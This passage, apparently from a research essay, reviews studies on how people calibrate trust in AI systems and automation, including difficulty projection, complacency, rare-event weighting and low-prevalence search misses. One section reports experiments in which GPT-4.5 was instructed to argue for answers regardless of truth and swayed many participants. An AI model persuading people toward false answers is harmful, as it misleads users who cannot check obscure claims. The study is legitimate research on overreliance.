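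The same mistake can affect research that uses models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may match people's responses to an experiment because its training text included the experiment's scenario. The match may then disappear when researchers try a new scenario. Famous experiments are a natural first check because their human results are available for comparison, but they are also the most likely to appear in a model's training text.

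## What errors on easy and hard tasks do to trust

In most experiments, people lose more trust in a system when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. They also gain more trust when it succeeds at a hard task. One success on an easy question therefore does little to raise their expectations for a hard one. This is some evidence against the claim that good answers to common questions make people trust answers to rare ones too much. But common questions are often easy, and users of a system that gets all of them right never see the failures that would make them most cautious.

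In 2006, the psychologists Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson described two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it missed targets or raised false alarms, either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more often, than people whose aid made errors only on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

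Their distrust was harmful because they now overruled the aid more often on the difficult trials. They needed it mainly on those trials, since they could presumably find most easy targets themselves. A person who fails at something easy will usually fail at something hard too, but this may not be true of a machine.

### Judging an AI system like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system much as they would judge a student from exam answers. In their theory, a student has a single level of ability, $\theta$, and each question has a single level of difficulty, $\delta$. The chance of a right answer, $p(\theta, \delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A hard success is stronger evidence of high ability than an easy success, and an easy failure is stronger evidence of low ability than a hard failure. One standard formula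 for exam results has all of these properties:

$$p(\theta,\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

In an invented example that fits the formula, someone thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets 99.3% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak system gets 90% and 20%. The table shows what the person should conclude from a single answer.

| What the system does | Chance that it is strong | Expected accuracy on another hard question |
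|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Gets an easy question right | 52% | 51% |
| Gets a hard question right | 80% | 68% |
| Gets an easy question wrong | 6% | 24% |
| Gets a hard question wrong | 20% | 32% |

An easy success barely raises expectations, because even a weak system gets most easy questions right. It would take about 14 easy successes to raise expectations as much as one hard success. Still, someone who treated each answer as fresh evidence could become very confident about hard questions after seeing hundreds of good answers to easy ones.

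This reasoning is sound if the system finds the same questions hard as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux add a second assumption, which they call human projection. People cannot easily tell what is hard for an AI system, so they rely partly on what is hard for people:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A.$$

Here $\delta_H$ is a question's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its true difficulty for the AI system, and $\tilde{\delta}_A$ is the difficulty people assume it has for the system. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people project human difficulty onto the system.

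Projection makes success on hard questions misleading. Suppose a system gets two thirds of questions right, whether people find them easy or hard. After seeing it solve one hard question, the person in the example would expect it to get 97% of easy questions right, but it would get a third of them wrong.

### Tests with mathematics problems

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school exam, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test. A version of ChatGPT from August 2023 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

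The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. When the share of adults who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, expectations fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 points for a person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They therefore trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. If people treat rare questions as hard ones, this is the opposite of what the first claim implies.

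In the next stage, each person estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the ten hardest problems, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised the estimate. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised estimates more than seeing it solve an easy one. The published slopes imply a difference of about 13 percentage points for the problems used. The difference was smaller after failures. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

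Dreyfuss and Raux point out that hard successes may also have had a larger effect because the problem whose result people saw was more similar to the one they were judging when both were hard. People may have reasoned directly from one hard problem to the other instead of forming a view of ChatGPT's overall ability. Either way, an easy success did less than a hard one to raise expectations for a hard problem.

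People knew little about how ChatGPT worked, and Dreyfuss and Raux accept that relying on what is hard for humans could therefore be entirely rational. It led to wrong estimates here because ChatGPT's errors on these problems followed a different pattern.

### Whether experience corrects the mistake

A further experiment gave participants much more feedback. They saw 60 problems, half easy and marked in blue, half hard and marked in green. They assigned each problem to a person or an AI system and immediately learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour, with a larger payment at stake.

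| Final choice | Success on blue (easy) | Success on green (hard) | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for both | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People for blue, AI for green | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

According to the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI system will never settle on the best choice, which is to split the tasks between the system and people. If the system does better than people on hard problems, that person will conclude that it is more capable and must also do better on easy ones.

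Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI system seemed. One group of 59 people used "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 used an unnamed "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI system for both colours, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the black-box group, 73% made the best choice, compared with 55% in the Morgan group.

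These results support a weaker version of the theory. Human-like presentation made people more likely to rely on the AI system for everything, but even in the Morgan group, most people learned to use it only where it did better. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to use the AI system for both colours, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second round because they think many participants in the earlier one misjudged which colour was harder for people.

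The participants had unusually good conditions for learning. Colours distinguished the two kinds of problem, each kind made up half of the total, and feedback was immediate. A user of an ordinary chatbot sees no label marking a question as rare, asks few rare questions, and may never learn which answers were wrong. Most participants could learn where the AI system was weaker, but that is only limited reassurance about rare facts.

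### An experiment with parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People at the website have checked all the answers, so a typical mistake is good advice about something the parent did not ask.

Some of these mistakes are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install a car seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much harder to excuse. The researchers selected five pairs of exchanges from real conversations. In each pair, two parents had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but other parents had rated one answer as a more reasonable misunderstanding.

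In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable mistakes and the other saw the stranger ones.

| | More reasonable mistakes | Stranger mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot in the next three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after its stranger mistakes than after its more reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. The difference in later use is less certain, because it is based on about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

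Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange mistakes misled people, since Dewey gave useful answers to a large majority of questions. But both groups saw two useless answers out of five, so even someone who ignored the mistakes' strangeness would have underestimated Dewey's accuracy. The experiment also used only one chatbot. To show that strange mistakes are a poor warning sign in general, researchers would need to test whether chatbots that make more strange mistakes are just as accurate overall as those that make fewer.

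The experiment varied how human a mistake seemed rather than how hard the question was, but it may be a better guide to what happens with obscure facts. A wrong date for a minor event looks like a very human mistake. One Google AI Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley museum to 1987 instead of 1986, an error any careful person might make. Advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza spread quickly because no sensible person would give it. If people react to mistakes as the parents did, users will lose little trust in a system over a wrong date, even when they discover it.

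### An experiment that found no clear difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues at Microsoft Research expected an AI tool's errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than its errors on hard tasks (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a line, and the more complex ones had up to seven boxes, some with a fork. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

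The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams. Each successful diagram earned them $0.50. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success should bid about $0.25, if they don't mind the risk.

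More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard tasks made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy tasks and 25 after failures on hard ones, but the gap before rounding was closer to one cent and was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$).

This is weak evidence that difficulty has no effect. The margin of error is about two cents either way, so easy failures could have lowered bids by three cents, as much as seeing two more failures did. Anthis and colleagues also found two exceptions. In a survey, easy failures lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard failures did. And among people who saw five easy failures, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than the others. The researchers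 had not planned this second comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Why the experiments disagree

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory may predict the Microsoft result, even though the result seems to contradict it. People saw one result in the mathematics experiment but ten in the diagram experiment, where everyone saw attempts at the same ten diagrams. People who saw the tool fail on five simple diagrams therefore also saw it succeed on five complex ones. The easy failures should have lowered their opinion of the tool, but the hard successes should have raised it.

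With the exam formula above, these effects cancel exactly. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the tool succeeds on diagram $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $r$ be the number of successes. The probability of seeing a particular set of results from a tool with ability $\theta$ is

$$\frac{e^{\,r\theta - \sum_i x_i\delta_i}}{\prod_i \left(1+e^{\theta-\delta_i}\right)}.$$

The term with $x_i\delta_i$ does not involve $\theta$, and the denominator is the same for everyone who sees the same diagrams. The results therefore affect a judgment of ability only through $r$, the number of successes. In the example of the strong and weak systems, the chance that the system is strong is 22% whether it fails the easy task and passes the hard one or does the reverse. Other formulas that fit the theory could predict a small difference in either direction.

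Two features of the diagram experiment may also have hidden an effect. Before bidding, participants saw a summary that included the percentage of failures, which may have drawn their attention to how many failures there were rather than where they occurred. The main comparison averaged bids over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

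Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that people care about how clearly they can see where a tool works, even if the pattern is unlike a person's. People happily use calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The diagram tool's pattern was obvious because it failed only on the simplest or only on the most complex diagrams, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with failures that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect such failures to reduce use more than failures on easy diagrams did. Errors on rare facts are more like the failures in the proposed experiment than those in the original, because users may not notice that wrong answers cluster on obscure subjects.

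The target-detection experiments of 2006 are harder to reconcile with the exam theory, because participants also saw a long series of results. One difference is that they were doing the same task as the aid. They could probably see an easy target that the aid missed, but might have overlooked a difficult one. Part of the extra distrust may therefore have come from noticing more of the aid's errors. If so, people would also notice few errors on obscure facts, where most cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

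### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors

How well human difficulty predicts a model's errors depends on the system and the subject. In 2023, ChatGPT's errors on school mathematics were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models, now old, on a wider range of tasks, and found that questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more highly trained models still made some errors on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking.

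Models have improved greatly since then, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they had become reliable on elementary questions. The test has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

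Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions in groups of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every group given several tries. A stricter score counts a group only if the model consistently answers all four questions correctly over repeated attempts. On this score, the five best averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every group given several tries.

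Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. The strict score still matters to anyone who uses a model repeatedly, because a right answer to one easy question does not guarantee a right answer to a very similar one, or even to the same question asked again. Under the exam theory, by contrast, a model that can reach gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest, as one of Google's did in 2025, should almost never miscount coffee mugs.

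The exam can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had trouble with. They built each group from a question that at least one of five models from early 2026 had answered wrongly in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be shocking in such a capable model. The exam therefore exaggerates the difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI, and the leading models probably do even better on a typical easy question.

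The kind of task may predict a model's errors better than how hard people find it. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so a model was at least about twice as likely to fail on those questions as on text-only ones. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

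Failures are similarly concentrated in other tests of vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of 2,876 questions in each of three attempts. For counting questions, the share was 62%. On text, the difference between people and models has narrowed. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. SimpleBench once reported that this average beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim. Someone who learned in 2024 that chatbots fail at simple riddles may now trust them too little on text. If that person has seen recent models do well on text, they may trust chatbots too much on pictures.

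Evaluators can use the answers of many models to estimate how hard each question is, instead of relying on how hard people find it. Users see too few answers to do this, so they have to guess from the question.

For obscure facts, human difficulty may be a reasonable guide to model difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux measure difficulty by the share of people who get a question wrong, so obscure facts, which hardly anyone knows, count as extremely difficult. Models also do worse on them, as Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages. Someone who expects a model to struggle where people do is therefore right to be more careful with obscure facts.

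But people may not think of an obscure fact as difficult. A local politician's birthday is simple information that anyone with the right document could find in seconds. Someone who has seen a model give famous people's birthdays correctly might expect the politician's to be just as easy. The experiments used mathematics problems, diagrams, targets and parenting advice, so they don't show whether people judge obscure facts to be easy or hard.

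## What a long run of correct answers does to trust

A run of correct answers can make people check a system less and follow its advice more, but people also accept wrong answers from AI models with no record of success. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), most people took an AI model's advice in their first conversation with it. They relied on it less after learning that its answers were wrong, but users seldom find out when an answer to a rare question is wrong.

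### What a user sees in 20 questions

Suppose someone asks System A, the invented service that gets half of its tail questions wrong, 20 questions in proportion to its traffic. Each question has a 5% chance of being a tail question, and a 2.5% chance of being a tail question that the system gets wrong. If the questions are independent of each other,

$$P(\text{no tail question}) = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

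$$P(\text{no tail error}) = (1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{20} = 0.975^{20} \approx 0.60.$$

More than a third of such users would have no evidence about how System A handles tail questions, and 60% would have received no wrong answer to a tail question. The table extends the calculation to more questions. The last column shows the results if the user recognises only one tail error in ten.

| Questions asked | Chance of no tail question | Chance of no tail error | Chance of recognising no tail error |
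|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 78% |
| 200 | Almost none | 0.6% | 61% |

After 200 questions, nearly everyone has received a wrong answer to a tail question, but most people still don't know it.

These samples are accurate on average. Of 1,000 people who each ask 20 questions, about 603 would get no tail error, 309 would get one and 88 would get two or more. Someone who gets one in 20 would put the rate of tail errors at 5%, twice the true figure. Most users therefore underestimate the rate, while a minority overestimate it. Real users differ more than the calculation allows, since a local historian may ask mostly tail questions and many people ask hardly any. If the same number of tail questions comes from fewer people, more than 60% of users will see no tail error.

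### Automation complacency

Researchers who study pilots and other operators use "complacency" to mean not watching an automated system closely enough because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures.

Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a consistently high or consistently low share of malfunctions. For others, the share alternated between high and low every 10 minutes.

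After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

The second result helps to explain the first. People with highly reliable automation apparently didn't look for failures because they were busy and the automated routine seemed to be detecting failures for them. Rarity may have contributed, since people miss rare targets in visual search even without automation. But if rarity were the whole explanation, they should also have missed the failures when they had nothing else to do.

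The constant groups included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the experiment did not test only long runs of success. Steady performance, good or bad, may be enough to make people stop paying attention. System A's accuracy varies greatly from one question to the next, which might keep users alert, but only if they notice the errors.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also examined automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from an imperfect aid or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. They concluded that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They give attention a central role in both problems, which fits the finding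 that complacency disappeared when people had only one task.

People often use a chatbot in the middle of another task, such as writing a report, so they may be in much the same position as the busy participants in the flight simulation. They are worse off in one respect, because the participants could catch a failure by watching the display, while nothing on a chatbot's screen shows that an obscure date is wrong. Paying more attention would help chatbot users only if it led them to look for another source.

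### How people weigh rare events they have experienced

People who do pay attention may still give rare failures too little weight. Psychologists have studied this with simple choices, such as one between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this problem and five others on 100 students. Half read a description of the probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click showed one possible outcome at no cost. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

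Students who learned by clicking took the gamble twice as often as students who read the probabilities (72% versus 36%). Across the six problems, students who learned by clicking tended to choose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability implied, while those who read the probabilities tended to choose as if it mattered more.

Small samples were one cause. Students typically clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes, which are less likely to include a rare event than a common one. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

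### Whether small samples explain everything

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that small samples account for almost all of the effect. Prospect theory is a leading account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices then agreed with prospect theory. In their own version of the experiment, 46 students estimated the probabilities, and their estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. On this view, people respond to rare events as prospect theory predicts but often have not seen them.

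Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error and still found a difference. They first adjusted the prizes until each of 121 students was roughly indifferent between a safer gamble and a riskier one, which had a 10% or 20% chance of a large prize. Some students then read the probabilities again. Others saw every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time, so their samples were complete. Students who read the probabilities chose the riskier gamble 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the balls, as if learning by experience gave the rare prize less weight.

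In a second experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost 3 points on average, and after each choice the screen showed what the other option would have lost. In the last 50 rounds, students chose as if the rare loss hardly mattered, taking the risk 80% of the time, even though they overestimated the chance of the loss, putting it at 27% on average. If that estimate had been right, the risky option would have lost them an average of 5.4 points a round.

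In two reanalyses and three new experiments, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the usual difference between choices from experience and choices from description reversed once they controlled for biased samples (*The reversed description-experience gap*). *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, describes this difference as systematic, so the disagreement is mainly about its causes.

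Sampling error would be enough to mislead users of System A, since 60% see no tail error in 20 questions. The dispute matters more for the remedy. If Fox and Hadar are right, people who have seen a fair sample of errors should take them seriously, but if Barron and Ursino are right, some will keep relying on the system even after seeing how often it fails. Publishing the accuracy on tail questions should help in either case, because it gives users a description so they don't have to rely on experience.

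Every click on a button in the gambles looked the same, so nothing warned the student that a loss was coming, but a chatbot user can sometimes tell that a question is unusual. The relevant chance of error is then System A's 50% error rate on tail questions, not the 2.5% of all its answers that are tail errors. A user could estimate the 2.5% exactly and still trust the answer to a tail question far too much.

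### How quickly people learn that reliability has changed

Hutchinson and colleagues ran three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one. The aid's accuracy usually changed without warning. In one condition, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the aid's real accuracy and did not fully catch up. The estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid had been right about the last ship.

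Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several mathematical models of how 240 of these students learned. One of the simplest is the delta rule. If $r_{t-1}$ is a person's previous estimate, and $x_t$ is 1 when the aid is right and 0 when it is wrong, the new estimate is

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1}).$$

The learning rate, $\alpha$, is the fraction of the gap between expectation and result that the person closes each time. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions has two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The person normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed.

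In the first two experiments, the slow learning rate averaged about 0.02, the fast one about 0.4, and the gap needed for a switch about 0.3. Suppose both of a person's estimates are at 95% after many correct answers. The table shows what the model predicts when the system makes one mistake and then gets the next question right.

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
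| Before the mistake | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After the mistake | 93% | 57% | 57% |
| After the next right answer | 93% | 74% | 93% |

A single mistake sharply lowers a user's trust, but one correct answer restores nearly all of it. A user who catches System A in an error about a medieval bishop, then sees it correctly name the capital of France, may soon trust it almost as much as before.

The same model implies that trust levels off as successes accumulate. At a slow learning rate of 0.02, all the answers from more than 100 answers ago together have only about 13% of the weight, so a thousand right answers would produce hardly more trust than a few hundred. Strickland and colleagues also tested a model in which people weight every past answer equally, so that a long good record makes them very slow to react to new failures. That model best described few students, at most 9% of the clear cases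 in any condition.

Students varied a great deal. In the condition where the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% and later recovered, a model that assumes no learning best fit 47% of the students with a clear result. These students may not have noticed any change, or they may not have been trying to track the aid's accuracy.

These were also easy conditions for learning. Students had one task, received feedback on every ship, and saw at most 160 of them. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people with far more experience might stop adjusting their estimates until something goes noticeably wrong. The aid's mistakes in these experiments were unrelated to the kind of ship, so students could learn how often it failed but couldn't practice learning which kinds of case it failed on, as a user of System A needs to do with queries.

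### Advice from AI models that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on people's reliance on modern language models. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants got about half right.

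They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and gave new answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

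Participants learned the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and ended with the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong on it. Some of these people saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation.

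| Final question | Feedback on earlier answers? | Switched after an all-right record | Switched after an all-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and right, hint only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Confident and right, hint only | No | 19% | 16% |

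Without feedback, people followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four about as often as one that had been right every time, and the difference was not significant. With feedback, they relied much less on the model that had been wrong. Even so, 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer followed it again, when about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. They did this even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Like Barron and Ursino's students, they did not fully act on what they knew.

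The instructions had warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, but this evidently was not enough to prevent them from being persuaded. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not.

### Whether success added to trust

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their main evidence is the fourth experiment, in which US adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant and got feedback after every question. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% took its side. After four conversations in which it was always right, 90% did, but the increase was not statistically significant. Human advisors persuaded 50% at the start and 51% after a perfect record.

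The comparison probably understates the effect of a good record. The advisors argued for the true answer about 80% of the time in the first conversations and half the time in the last, and true answers are easier to defend. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer starting point, in which the advisor was equally likely to be right or wrong, agreement with GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and the increase was not statistically significant with another reasonable starting point.

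The third experiment also suggests that people can come to trust a model more if their trust is not already high. Without feedback, 44% of people gave up a confident, correct answer after talking to the model. The figure was 67% among those who had learned that the model was right four times, and 21% among those who had learned that it was wrong four times. Confirmed success therefore raised reliance about as much as confirmed failure lowered it. This comparison was not planned. The feedback may also have worked partly by lowering people's confidence in themselves, since it showed them they had been wrong about two questions they felt sure of.

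These results support the claim that success leads to overreliance, but only when people know about the success. Users can most easily confirm that an answer is correct when the question is common, because they often know the answer already or soon find out.

Much of people's initial reliance on the model seems to come from its arguments, so a fluent argument can mislead someone who has never seen the model get anything right. Prior beliefs about AI may also contribute. Almost all participants who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI system, and it persuaded far more people in the first conversation than human advisors did. But it also wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. In the third experiment, people in the feedback groups took the model's side in 61–74% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, but followed only about 30% of first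 hints. A belief that AI is usually right should have made the hints persuasive too.

People were better at resisting false arguments when they already knew something about the question. Across the four experiments, those who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 points more likely to accept a true argument from a language model than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Someone who asks about an obscure fact usually has little confidence in any answer, so a false argument may persuade them as easily as a true one.

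The experiments differ from everyday use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and were not paid for being right, and the model was trying to persuade them. Ordinary errors are unintentional, and a model free to choose its answer might be more or less persuasive. The researchers also did not vary how common the questions were. To test the claim directly, they could give one of two groups a long run of correct answers to common questions, then show both groups the same wrong answers to rare questions.

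Feedback would probably also help users of System A less than it helped participants in the laboratory. Participants who learned to distrust the model had seen it fail four times in a row. A user of System A gets a wrong answer to a tail question only about once every 40 questions, and most of the answers in between are right. If people learn as the students in the ship experiments did, their confidence will usually have recovered long before the next tail error.

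## Why people checking for rare errors miss them

Users and reviewers can catch some of a system's errors by checking its answers, but people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Radiologists at one hospital missed 30% of a set of breast cancers during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases had cancer. A person checking text can also read a wrong answer without realizing that it is wrong.

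### The low-prevalence effect

The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the problem in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They had people look for targets in simulated baggage X-rays and varied the prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

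Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suggested that someone who has pressed the "absent" key a hundred times may press it again out of habit, then notice the mistake. When people could correct their last response, most of the extra misses disappeared. But in later experiments reviewed by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the option to correct a response helped only in simple searches. People still missed many rare targets in harder ones.

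People also seem more likely to miss a kind of target the rarer that kind is. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. Still, a reviewer who often catches wrong dates in a chatbot's answers might miss a type of error that hardly ever occurs.

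### Cancers slipped into ordinary screening

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so it was still rare. Nine months after this stage ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

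| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancer) | Test session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as suspicious | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Most of the missed cancers were visible to someone looking for them. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

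The 30% may not be the radiologists' usual miss rate, because Birdwell chose the cases to cover a range of tumour types and difficulty levels. Some of the mammograms were taken a year or two before the patient's diagnosis, and a radiologist had already read them as normal.

The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought real patients were at stake, which would have reduced misses in ordinary work. But knowing that researchers would score their answers could have made them more careful in the test session. Varying prevalence alone is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

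### Whether people see less or demand more evidence

A radiologist who misses a cancer may be unable to tell it from normal tissue, or may notice something odd but want stronger evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It uses the hit rate $H$, the share of targets that people report, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of target-free cases that they wrongly report:

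$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

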